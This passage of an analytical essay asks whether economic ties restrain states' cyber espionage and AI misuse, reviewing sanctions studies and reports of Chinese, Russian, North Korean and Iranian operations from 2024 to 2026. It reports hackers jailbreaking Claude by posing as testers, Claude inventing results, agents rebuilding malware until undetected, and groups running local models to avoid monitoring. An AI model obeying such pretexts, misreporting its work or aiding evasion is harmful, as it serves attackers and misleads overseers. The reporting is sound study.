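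Yoo and Lee used a two-stage model because whatever leads a government to impose sanctions may also lead the target to spy. The first stage predicts whether one state will have export sanctions on another, using the previous year's sanctions, how similarly the two vote at the United Nations, their relative dependence on each other's trade, and how democratic both are. The second stage predicts the number of espionage incidents and includes the prediction error from the first stage, which should help predict the spying if a hidden cause is behind both the sanctions and the spying.

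The second stage also accounts for earlier espionage, the attacker's cyber capacity, the difference in product complexity, internet use, strategic rivalry, armed conflict, democracy and the year. In simplified form, the model is

expected incidents = exp(0.927 × export sanctions + 4.937 × rivalry + other factors)

Export sanctions and rivalry are each coded as 1 if present and 0 if not. The coefficient for export sanctions is 0.927, so sanctions are associated with exp(0.927), or about 2.53, times as many expected incidents. Its standard error is 0.383, which gives a rough 95 percent range of 0.176 to 1.678, or between 1.2 and 5.4 times as many incidents. The coefficient for rivalry is 4.937, which corresponds to about 139 times as many.

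The effects of rivalry and sanctions multiply, so the same sanctions add far more expected espionage operations between rivals than between other states. If a state would otherwise carry out one recorded operation against a rival every five years, the model predicts one every two years under export sanctions from that rival. For two states that are not rivals but are otherwise the same, it predicts one every 700 years without sanctions and one every 275 years with them.

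Yoo and Lee ran several versions of the model to see whether the result depended on their choices.

| Version of the model | Observations | Multiple for export sanctions | Rough 95% range | Multiple for rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 711,044 | 2.5 | 1.2 to 5.4 | 139 |
| No adjustment for the year | 747,716 | 2.2 | 1.03 to 4.8 | 148 |
| Only politically relevant pairs | 68,422 | 2.9 | 1.3 to 6.2 | 30 |
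| Different incident data (EuRepoC) | 788,244 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.2 | 23 |
| Only observations with no missing data | 510,244 | 2.6 | 1.1 to 6.2 | 102 |

The estimate for sanctions stays between 2 and 3, although two of the ranges begin barely above 1. The estimate for rivalry falls a great deal, partly because DCID's compilers looked only for incidents between active rivals, so the data lack most spying between other states. EuRepoC, the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, has no such limit, and there the multiple for rivalry is 23. Rivalry is still a much better predictor than sanctions in every version.

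The study also partly tests Akoto's 2024 finding. In the main model, countries with similar products spied on each other more, but the difference could have been due to chance. It was clearer in the EuRepoC version, which includes attackers outside government. Cyber capacity mattered in every version. Each additional point on the index Yoo and Lee used was associated with about three times as many incidents, which fits Akoto's view that capability determines who can keep attacking.

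### Sanctions or hostility

Governments mostly impose export sanctions on states they already consider dangerous, which would spy on them anyway. Yoo and Lee account for rivalry, but only as present or absent, so the United States and a rival it has come close to fighting get the same score as two rivals that mostly exchange insults. If governments sanction their most hostile rivals, some of the 153 percent is due to hostility rather than the sanctions.

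Comparing each pair of countries with itself over time would remove the effect of the pair's long-standing hostility. Yoo and Lee did not include a separate baseline for each pair, on the grounds that this can create bias when past spying affects later sanctions. Their estimate therefore depends heavily on comparing sanctioned pairs with unsanctioned ones. North Korea adds little information about the effect of changing sanctions, because the United States has restricted exports to it since 1955 and the sanctions variable was 1 throughout.

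The two-stage method is meant to deal with this problem, and the first-stage error did not help to predict spying. Yoo and Lee take this as a sign that hidden causes are not distorting the result. But the test is weak, because the error's coefficient was 0.201 with a standard error of 0.741, so a large distortion in either direction would have gone unnoticed. The method also assumes that UN voting and trade dependence affect spying only by making sanctions more or less likely. States that vote against each other may well spy on each other for reasons unrelated to sanctions, and Akoto's 2021 study gives reason to think that trade affects hacking directly.

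Theft can also cause sanctions. Yoo and Lee respond that governments usually punish hacking by freezing the assets of particular people and companies, and their variable excludes such freezes. One of their own examples shows that the distinction is not always clear. In October 2018 the United States restricted exports to the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, and days later prosecutors accused it of stealing secrets from the American company Micron. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

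The way the data treat China probably pushes the estimate in the other direction. The sanctions database lists China as a target of American export sanctions only from 2017, although the United States had restricted sales of military technology to it for years. Much of the Chinese spying in DCID, including the theft of data on the F-35 fighter, therefore counts as spying by an unsanctioned state. Yoo and Lee argue that tighter American licensing rules in 2007 encouraged the thefts that followed. If so, their main variable misses some of the effect they want to measure. But China had ample reason to steal fighter designs even without the new rules, since no American government would have sold them.

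### Operations missing from the data

Researchers can count a hacking operation only if the victim finds it, someone makes it public and someone names the attacker. Oppenheimer (2024) follows these steps from attack to public report and warns that some attacks are much easier to observe than others. Companies have reason to keep quiet, because news of a theft can hurt their share price. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Secret Cyber Wars* describes how some states use hackers for hire, which makes it harder to tell whether a government was responsible.

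Missing operations would matter less if every state's operations were equally likely to be exposed. Suppose a sanctioned and an unsanctioned state each carry out 100 operations, and investigators expose 20 percent of the first state's and 10 percent of the second's. The data will then include 20 operations by the first and 10 by the second, so sanctions will seem to double espionage even though they have no effect. If the main estimate of 2.5 contained a bias of this size, the true multiple would be about 1.3. Nobody knows the real exposure rates, but security firms have commercial reasons to concentrate on the countries that worry their customers most.

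The choice of news sources can affect data on hacking. Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn report in *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* that the United States suffered 48.8 percent of the events recorded for 2014 to 2024. From 2025 their database also drew on news in more than 65 languages, and the American share fell to 36.9 percent. They attribute the change to better coverage. Most of their events are ordinary crime, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much researchers miss when they study state hacking.

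Accusations also come mostly from one side. Western security firms have done most of the public reporting on state hackers, according to *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, and news outlets then choose the stories that interest their own audiences. The Russian firm Kaspersky, however, has exposed several Western operations. In 2015 it described hackers it called the Equation Group, who had victims in more than 30 countries and whom other researchers linked to the NSA. Chinese firms now publicly accuse the United States of hacking as well.

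Stuxnet shows how much the public record of cyber operations depends on luck. A small security company in Belarus found it in 2010 after a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. If the worm had stayed inside the enrichment plant, Iran might have kept blaming faulty parts. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that American intelligence agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 alone, more than half of DCID's total for all states over 21 years. The two counts are not directly comparable, because DCID can treat many related intrusions as one incident, but differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

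DCID's compilers tried to correct for this, and version 2.0 contains more American operations than other collections do. They still had to rely on public attribution, and US Army Cyber Command helped rebuild the dataset. The compilers acknowledge that they cannot remove the resulting bias.

This bias probably exaggerates the effect of sanctions. The United States and its allies are rarely under export sanctions from the states they spy on, so their unrecorded operations make unsanctioned states appear to hack less than they do. The bias may also exaggerate how peaceful democracies are. In Yoo and Lee's main model, two full democracies have about 91 percent fewer incidents between them than a pair that includes a complete autocracy. But the Snowden documents also showed that Britain had hacked the largest phone company in Belgium, an ally and close trading partner, and the operation might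 never have become public without the leak.

American operations against Iran are a different problem for the claim. In 2019 American hackers reportedly wiped a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers. The United States has more to lose from a collapse of world trade than almost any other state, but Iran was under sanctions, so the United States had almost no trade with it to lose and could expect its other trading partners to overlook the attack. A forecast based only on the attacker's economic ties would have missed both this operation and Stuxnet.

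### Destructive attacks and AI

None of these studies tests Nye's claim that trade might prevent destruction between major powers. DCID's 46 degradation incidents are too few for a precise answer. Even if sanctioned and unsanctioned states had each carried out 23, and the incidents were independent, the 95 percent range for the ratio between the two groups would run from about 0.6 to 1.8. The incidents are not independent, because a few states carried out most of them.

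A low number of destructive attacks would not alone show that trade was restraining states either. States may avoid these attacks because they seldom achieve much. On DCID's ten-point severity scale, few incidents reach five or six and none goes higher. Only 2.8 percent of all incidents, about 12, led the victim to make a concession.

DCID also ends in 2020, before hackers could hand much of their work to AI agents. *Cyber and digital technologies*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025, calls AI the "defining variable" in cybersecurity. Akoto's finding about persistence is the most likely to go out of date, because it depends on the high cost of building a capable hacking force. If AI agents can replace some of the trained staff, states of middling capability could begin to attack persistently. The link between sanctions and espionage might then become stronger,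 because more of the sanctioned states with a motive to spy could do so.

### Which half of the claim the numbers support

The studies modestly support the part of the claim about states without access to markets, but only for espionage. They give almost no support to the part about states with much to lose. Openness to trade did not predict which states kept attacking, and the kind of trade associated with fewer attacks may reduce them by leaving less to steal.

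Even the supported half of the claim may be true for a different reason than the claim supposes. As with North Korea's thefts, sanctions could increase spying by removing a restraint or by creating a need. Yoo and Lee favour need, in this case for technology, but they counted only spying on the countries that imposed the sanctions, which both explanations predict. Data on spying against other countries would better distinguish the two. If a state under American chip controls also spied more on chipmakers in countries that still traded freely with it, need would be the better explanation, because the state would still have that trade to lose.

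## Which states have been found misusing AI, 2024 to 2026

AI companies and security firms have caught hackers and propagandists from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran using AI against other countries. The most autonomous break-ins publicly tied to a government came from China, which has far more trade to lose than the other three. North Korean hackers also use AI widely, but in October 2026 people were still directing their operations.

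The record of states found misusing AI from 2024 to 2026 fits poorly with the idea that states shut out of world markets will misuse AI most. However, the record has large gaps because AI companies mainly see what their own customers do.

### The first disclosures, February 2024

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described the first named cases, in which five hacking groups had used OpenAI's models. Two groups were Chinese, and the others were from Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Russian group, part of the military intelligence agency GRU, asked about satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group looked for foreign experts on its country and drafted messages meant to deceive them. The Iranian group asked for help with deceptive emails and code, and the Chinese groups translated technical papers and fixed scripts.

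OpenAI closed the accounts involved, and Microsoft had found no significant attack that depended on the models. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes a typical example of misuse, in which a North Korean group used a model to study a publicly known flaw in a Windows support tool. Microsoft calls the group Emerald Sleet, and most others call it Kimsuky.

Chinese and North Korean hackers asked for much the same help and faced the same obstacle, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in any of the four countries. China's trade with the United States did not give its hackers easier access.

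### An espionage campaign run mostly by Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that hackers had used its AI model, Claude, to carry out break-ins, whereas earlier groups had only asked models for advice. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic did not name the victims, but The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) lists the kinds of target as large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

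The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation on its own, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

That figure measures how much of the work was automated. People still chose the targets and, by Anthropic's account, made four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to go from scouting a network to breaking into it. Economic ties can influence only human decisions like these. An official who feared sanctions could have called off the campaign, however much of the work was automated.

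Claude also overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, claiming to have passwords that did not work or secrets that were already public. The hackers had to check its work, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security researchers doubted the account. They complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces other firms would need to check it, and that an AI company gains from making its product look powerful. Others doubted that hackers could get so much out of a model that often frustrated honest users, but this view became harder to sustain after several companies described similar operations in 2026. The lack of published evidence still matters for the link to China. Anthropic had high confidence in that link, while MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking operations, calls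 the group a "likely China nexus" actor.

If Anthropic is right, the campaign was more of the spying that China's trade had already failed to prevent, but now a few people could spy on 30 organisations at once.

### Agents spread to other hackers, 2026

In March 2026 Microsoft found that hackers were not yet using AI agents at scale. Six months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described hacking operations that the company had disrupted since December 2025. In most of them, AI had carried out or coordinated the attack. The hackers included spies, criminals and a lone political activist.

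The main Russian case involved a group whose conduct matches that of Midnight Blizzard, the foreign intelligence hackers behind the SolarWinds breach. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. People chose the targets, while AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected.

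Anthropic also found a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably in Changsha, that targeted about 50 organisations. Two members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group's AI agents found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Thirteen other agents gathered public material, including American military documents, on a fixed schedule without supervision.

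It is unclear whether the Changsha group worked for the state. The information it collected matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. However, Anthropic writes that the hackers concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, though they also retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. They may have been contractors, or students building a portfolio. A foreign government that wanted to punish China for their work would first have to decide whether they worked for the state.

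Google's threat analysts reported a similar trend in September (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). They went further in November in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which Google announced in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Google said attackers now use AI to scan software updates continuously, work out which flaw each update fixes and build an attack on anyone who has not yet installed it, all without human involvement.

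*Google*, Mancini's (2026) article for The Hill, has a headline stronger than its finding. It reports that Google had moved its threat rating to a stage in which AI carries out several parts of an attack, with at least one human operator still involved. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said the attacks exploit unfixed problems faster and more often but don't use groundbreaking methods. Google was promoting its own AI defence products in the same announcement.

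### North Korea's hackers and Kimsuky's private models

On 29 October 2026, Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) ranked eight North Korean groups on a four-stage scale. According to the summary in IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), three groups had reached the top stage, where AI is part of their whole workflow. Four were one stage below, and Emerald Sleet was at the second-lowest stage.

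One of the three leading groups is Jade Sleet, better known as TraderTraitor. Over five days in June, it posed as an invented company looking for recruits, then did the same with two more. Another group produced more than 100 deceptive documents aimed at South Korean targets, dozens of them within minutes. The group that places remote workers in foreign companies uses AI to write their résumés and interview answers and to keep each false identity consistent. Microsoft had already concluded in March that AI was helping such workers keep their jobs longer, CyberScoop reported.

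Microsoft judged that people were still directing all of these operations. Two groups had just begun to use ARTEX, a freely available AI agent for testing computer defences. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft took this as a sign that North Korea will adopt new AI tools as soon as they come out. TraderTraitor robbed Binance on the day Microsoft published its ranking, so the ranking is not evidence of whether AI helped with that theft.

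Kimsuky's low place in the ranking may be misleading. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky had set up software for running AI models on its own machines, along with a system for searching documents (Reuters, *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks*, 2026). Genians thought these tools could help the group automate attacks, analyse stolen material and write more convincing deceptive messages (Asharq Al-Awsat, *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says*, 2026). When hackers run a model on their own server, no AI company can read their requests or close their account. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI to build smarter* presents avoiding that monitoring as one of the group's aims.

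Genians' evidence comes from files on a server that Kimsuky used to control hacked computers. Nobody has independently confirmed it, though the security newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 finds it credible in *THE OFFLINE TURN* because it is consistent with the group's earlier habits. The files, which also included tools for building AI agents, show that Kimsuky was preparing to use AI in private, but not what it has done with AI.

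### Propaganda and surveillance

Influence operations are the best-documented misuse by Russia and Iran. Anthropic removed the account of a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to write pro-Russian news for a local radio station and produce forged government documents. The operators of four other accounts wrote for Russian state media, and one of them helped spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the country's September 2025 election.

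Three Iranian Claude accounts belonged to people working for state propaganda institutions. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one of them attributed false claims to American research institutes, including CSIS. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users hid their location with foreign phone numbers and internet connections, but they named their employers in their conversations with Claude.

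OpenAI reported similar findings in October 2026, according to The Record. Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Iranian operators published or republished nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but their AI-written comments attracted little attention. Most of the influence campaigns Anthropic found also had small audiences. The campaigns with the widest reach used radio and television stations that already had audiences.

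Anthropic's report traces one influence operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The case is a problem for any theory built on these four states, because the Emirates is one of the world's most open trading economies. The operator ran about 300 false social media accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood, copied the identity of a real human rights organisation and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The Emirates had strong commercial reasons to protect its reputation, and it depends on American technology. Its officials may have thought that nobody would notice, or that its partners would not care.

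China's most troubling uses of Claude involved watching people abroad. One operator, who spoke no Arabic, used it to try to recruit informants in Syria with access to Uyghur fighters. Others compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese church leaders and Tibetan exiles. Iranian users built files on hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Another Iranian user compiled handbooks for tracking American warships from public sources, though Anthropic does not report any resulting attack. Both governments also used Claude to watch their own citizens, a form of repression that trading partners do not usually punish.

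### Getting around sanctions

Sanctioned states also use AI to evade sanctions. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold 2026), a RUSI study, distinguishes AI-assisted evasion, where a model helps with separate tasks, from AI-enabled evasion, where it runs a whole scheme. Arnold finds that North Korea and Iran already practise AI-assisted evasion. Generative models can forge large numbers of bank statements, identity papers and ship registrations, which banks still check largely by hand. AI can also manage the paperwork of large networks of shell companies.

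The claims about AI running whole schemes are mostly forecasts. Arnold expects the shift over three to five years, assuming AI use keeps rising. The study's interviews ended in November 2025. The US State Department, which enforces many of the sanctions, funded the study.

Anthropic also reports that a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find Chinese and Hong Kong intermediaries who could supply German magnetic sensors, and to write requests that hid the buyer. The manager's notes to a superior, written in Russian, described the route as a way around European controls through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". This was AI-assisted evasion in Arnold's sense, with a person in charge throughout.

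Exclusion from markets led to this scheme, because a state that can buy sensors openly has no need to hide the buyer. But the scheme also relied on China, a country with strong trade ties whose companies could still buy from Germany.

### Comparing the four states

The table draws partly on earlier sections and leaves out attacks not shown to have involved AI, such as North Korea's theft from Binance and Iran's reported attacks on water utilities.

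| State | Economic exposure | Main purposes of AI use | Most autonomous documented operation | Worst documented effect with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Exported about $3.6 trillion of goods in 2024, or 19% of output | Spying on governments, companies and exiles; weapons research | Campaign of 2025, with Claude doing 80% to 90% of the work | Break-ins at a few of about 30 organisations |
| Russia | Goods trade worth 35% of output in 2025, little of it with the EU | Spying on Ukraine and its supporters; propaganda; buying restricted goods | Agents that rebuilt malware after security products detected it | Data-wiping attack on a Polish manufacturer, with code that a language model probably wrote |
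| North Korea | Recorded trade of $2.7 billion in 2024, 98% of it with China | Theft, salaries under false names, spying | First use of an AI hacking agent by two groups, October 2026 | Fraudulent salaries; a software compromise in August 2026, probably with AI help |
| Iran | American sanctions since 2018 and restored UN sanctions since 2025; sells most of its oil to China | Propaganda; watching opponents, Israelis and American ships | Automated profiling of hundreds of people | False claims in the name of American institutes during a war |

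Among the four states, China trades the most and has let AI do the most, while North Korea trades the least and its hackers had only begun to try agents by late October 2026. This is the opposite of what the "nothing to lose" reading predicts. Four states are too few to establish a rule, and one undiscovered operation could change how they rank.

### Excluded states or capable ones

Technical capacity explains the order better. China and Russia have large, experienced hacking forces and many engineers, and were running complicated intrusions long before they had AI. This fits Akoto's finding that a state's capability predicts persistent attacks better than its openness to trade.

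AI has also changed the four states' aims very little. North Korea still wants money, Russia still wants to defeat Ukraine, China still watches exiles and prepares for a conflict over Taiwan, and Iran still pursues its opponents and Israel. IntelFusions describes North Korea's hackers as using AI to reach old goals faster. China's ambitions toward Taiwan are also decades old. One Chinese researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

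Market exclusion helped shape a few of the older aims that states now pursue with AI. Without sanctions, North Korea would have more legal ways to earn money, and Russia would not need to disguise its purchases of German sensors. Exclusion may therefore explain why these two states use AI for theft and smuggling, but it does not explain how far they have automated their spying.

The best remaining support for the claim that trade restrains states comes from the record of destructive attacks. The one documented case of a state destroying data with AI-written code was an attack on Poland by Russia, which had lost most of its European trade. There are no public reports of China using its more capable agents to damage anything. Nye would have predicted this pattern, but we would also expect it if Russia attacked Poland because of the war in Ukraine and China was saving its access for a war of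 its own. One small attack is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

### What AI companies cannot see

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. This is a large sample, but it covers only one company's customers. The four states' hackers also use models from OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies, as well as models they run on their own machines. None of the hacking, influence, surveillance or weapons cases in Anthropic's September report came from North Korea, although Microsoft counted eight North Korean groups using AI. A reader with only Anthropic's report could conclude that North Korea, the most isolated state, misused AI the least.

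The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic calls its cases the "most notable and novel" it has found and says they are not typical. Five cases from one country and eight from another therefore can't be used to estimate how often each country misuses AI. Anthropic can't follow an influence campaign once the operators take the text elsewhere, so it depends on outside research to learn what happened next.

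Local models are a bigger gap, and Kimsuky is not alone in using them. The Chinese researcher who simulated strikes on Taiwan connected the software to a model running on an internal network. A consultant for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to design a system that can monitor all 25 million SIM cards in the country. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but could not shut the system down.

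According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own. One of those customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a person. Anthropic saw the request only because the Chinese company had forwarded it.

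Operations by the United States and its allies hardly appear in these reports. American companies write most of them, and the US government is one of their customers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An American intelligence agency that uses AI to hack a foreign network under such a contract is probably a customer in good standing, while a Chinese agency doing the same thing breaks the company's rules. The UAE case shows that the reports sometimes cover American partners, but it does not make up for the missing American cases, which matter here because the United States has so much trade to lose.

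### How AI could change the calculation

A state goes ahead with an operation when B > D + p × q × S, where B is its expected gain minus the operation's cost. The best-documented change is that operations have become cheaper. Anthropic describes single operators doing work that used to take teams, and Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) also finds that sophisticated capabilities are getting cheaper. The possible gain from each operation has changed much less.

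By making operations cheaper, AI could make economic ties matter more, at least for small operations. Suppose an operation is worth 6 to any state that carries it out. It costs 5 to run without AI and 1 with AI, so AI raises the gain from 1 to 5. The expected losses from discovery and damage below come from the invented cases in earlier sections.

| State | Expected cost (D + p × q × S) | Without AI (B = 1) | With AI (B = 5) |
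|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned outsider | 3.6 | Holds back | Goes ahead |
| Very large trading state that spies | 4 | Holds back | Goes ahead |
| Trading state that expects its partners to do little | 9 | Holds back | Holds back |
| Trading state that expects a response more often | 25 | Holds back | Holds back |

Without AI, no state attacks, and a shortage of skilled staff can be mistaken for restraint. Once AI reduces the work required, whether a state attacks depends on how much it fears losing trade. States outside the trading system attack, consistent with the "nothing to lose" reading, but so do very large trading states, which expect little punishment for spying.

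This is conjecture, because the four states already had capable hackers. Better evidence would come from excluded governments that lack them. The closest case so far is in northern Yemen, where Anthropic found a group using Claude in place of software engineers to design guided missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. The case didn't involve hacking, but it shows how AI can replace staff that an isolated group lacks.

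AI can raise or lower p, the chance that others identify the attacker. Anthropic writes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who carried it out. Suppose states were behind 90 of every 100 highly skilled intrusions, and AI then lets criminals carry out 200 more. The states' share falls to 30 percent, and an investigator who attributes every such intrusion to a state will be wrong 70 percent of the time. This has partly happened already. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reported that criminals were attacking financial companies with the same agent that two North Korean groups had adopted. Some hackers also run their attacks on stolen AI accounts, so the activity appears to come from the accounts' owners.

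AI companies, however, can have unusually good evidence of who is responsible. Investigators normally see only what hackers leave in the victim's network, but an AI company can read the instructions hackers give its model. Anthropic could identify the Iranian propagandists because they had told Claude where they worked. This helps only while hackers use other people's models. If more of them do what Kimsuky apparently did, AI will make attribution harder overall. There isn't enough evidence yet to tell which effect is larger.

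No one has documented a change in q, the chance that partners respond. It will plausibly fall for small operations, because a government that struggles to respond to one intrusion won't respond to hundreds. AI companies can close accounts without waiting for governments, but this is a light penalty. In one biology case, an operator Anthropic had banned was back within days.

AI may reduce S, the value of what partners can withhold, if it makes sanctions easier to evade. Russia's purchases through China show how this could work, though nobody has measured how much AI has added to what smugglers could already do.

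The effect on D, the damage that comes back to the attacker, is the most speculative. An agent that chooses its own route through a network might reach systems its operators never meant to touch, including ones at home. WannaCry and NotPetya spread that way without AI. The nearest AI case did not involve a state. Mancini recounts that in July 2026 rogue OpenAI models breached the technology start-up Hugging Face. A government that took this risk seriously might restrict its agents tightly, since losing control of one would harm the country's own economy and could start an unintended crisis. NotPetya, though, suggests that some intelligence services launch attacks without knowing how far the damage will spread.

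## Ranking AI misuse risk and using economic ties, 2022 to 2026

Which state is most likely to misuse AI depends on the kind of operation. North Korea is the most likely to steal money, and China is the most likely to steal technology and to hold access to other countries' infrastructure. Russia and Iran are the most likely to carry out destructive attacks. Lack of trade explains only part of this ranking. Governments have nonetheless tried to use economic ties to limit misuse, mainly by restricting who can buy advanced chips and use frontier models. These restrictions have kept technology from rivals, but governments have rarely offered access in return for good conduct.

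### The risk by kind of operation

The table compares each state's aims and demonstrated abilities with what it would lose if others punished it. It also draws on hacking from before these states used AI, because their aims have changed little since.

| Operation | States of most concern | Main reason | Part played by exclusion from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of money | North Korea | It wants the income, and its hackers have stolen billions | Moderate, since it has few legal exports and other states have little left to threaten |
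| Theft of technology | China, then Russia | China's industries can use what its hackers take, and Russia needs parts for its war | Small for China, large for Russia |
| Espionage | China and Russia, then North Korea and Iran | All four spy, so skill decides the order | Small |
| Influence | Russia and Iran | Both run large propaganda institutions | Small, since officials of the United Arab Emirates, an open economy, did it too |
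| Prepared access to infrastructure | China, then Russia | Both seem to want the option of sabotage in a war | None |
| Destruction | Russia and Iran now, China in a war over Taiwan | Russia and Iran have done it before | Unclear, because wars and rivalries explain most cases |

The evidence is strongest for theft of money, because investigators can trace stolen cryptocurrency, and weakest for influence, because it depends heavily on what a few American AI companies chose to publish. Those companies say little about the United States and its allies, so the table omits those countries. An Iranian official would probably rank the United States and Israel first for destruction, and could cite Stuxnet as evidence.

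AI is most likely to change the ranking of states for espionage, because that ranking depends on skill. *Sovereign by necessity* reports tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network. Eighteen months earlier, models had made almost no progress on it. A full attempt cost about £65. If hacking skill becomes that cheap, sanctioned states with few hackers could move up the ranking.

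### North Korea and China compared

The $6.36 billion Binance theft was worth between 17 and 22 percent of North Korea's yearly output. The same amount would be 0.03 percent of China's output, which is about $19 trillion. China's leaders have little reason to rob an exchange even if nobody would punish them. Fear of losing trade may also hold them back, but this can't be inferred from their record because they would probably not steal anyway.

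The ranking reverses for technology theft, where China is a greater risk than North Korea. China's industries can use stolen designs that North Korea's cannot, and China expects little punishment even though it has far more trade to lose.

Past destructive attacks give a rough starting estimate of the yearly chance of another. North Korean hackers carried out such attacks in four of the eighteen years from 2009 to 2026 (2011, 2013, 2014 and 2017). The rule for short records used in the Russian case gives a yearly chance of (4 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 25 percent. Counting only the nine years since 2017 gives (0 + 1)/(9 + 2), or about 9 percent, which is probably the better estimate because the hackers have turned to theft. No government has publicly blamed China for a comparable attack on the United States from 2009 to 2026, so the same rule gives 5 percent. Even that is probably too high, because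 the rule never gives zero.

These chances don't distinguish between wiping a few thousand office computers and causing a national blackout. The figures below are invented, apart from the chance for North Korea, which is close to the 9 percent above. The chance for China is based on an assumed 2 percent yearly risk of war over Taiwan and an assumed 50 percent chance that China would then use its access to American infrastructure.

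| | North Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a destructive attack in a year | 10% | 1% |
| Damage if it happens | $0.5 billion | $200 billion |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $2 billion |

In this example, North Korea is ten times as likely to attack, but China accounts for forty times as much expected damage. The two threats also need different defences. Better security at exchanges and South Korean banks would help most against North Korea. Against China, defenders need to find the intruders already in their power and water networks, and governments need to avoid a war over Taiwan, in which trade would no longer restrain China.

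A single list of "rogue states" hides all this. It would rank North Korea first for every operation, partly because of attacks at least nine years old. It would probably omit China, even though the most autonomous break-ins publicly tied to a government came from there, and would certainly omit the United Arab Emirates.

### Chip controls since 2022

American controls on AI chips have served two conflicting aims. One is denial, which means keeping a rival's AI weaker by withholding chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls of October 2022 to the belief that China could misuse AI or gain an advantage by reaching human-level AI first. The other aim is dependence, which means selling China enough chips that it keeps relying on American suppliers and, unlike under denial, has something to lose.

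Cutting off chip sales also creates leverage slowly, because a company keeps the chips it has already bought. If it needs to replace a fifth of them each year, it still has four-fifths of its computing power a year after the cutoff.

| Date | Decision | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China | Denial |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers | Both |
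| May 2025 | Trump's government announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China allowed case by case | Dependence |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever they are | Denial |
| 19 November 2026 | Limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies abroad | Denial |

The Diffusion Rule came closest to offering access in return for conduct. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it was meant to give advanced American AI to those who accepted certain security terms and keep it from malicious actors. The rule gave eighteen close allies preferential access, gave countries under American arms embargoes almost none, and capped access for the rest. Its terms mostly concerned keeping chips secure, not how a government's hackers behaved. Some allies facing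 caps objected, and the rule's main obligations never took effect.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), began reviewing license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Records released by a congressional committee show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS approved 879,868 for China, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). The records mark the chips as approved but not shipped (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026), so it is unclear how much dependence the policy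 has created.

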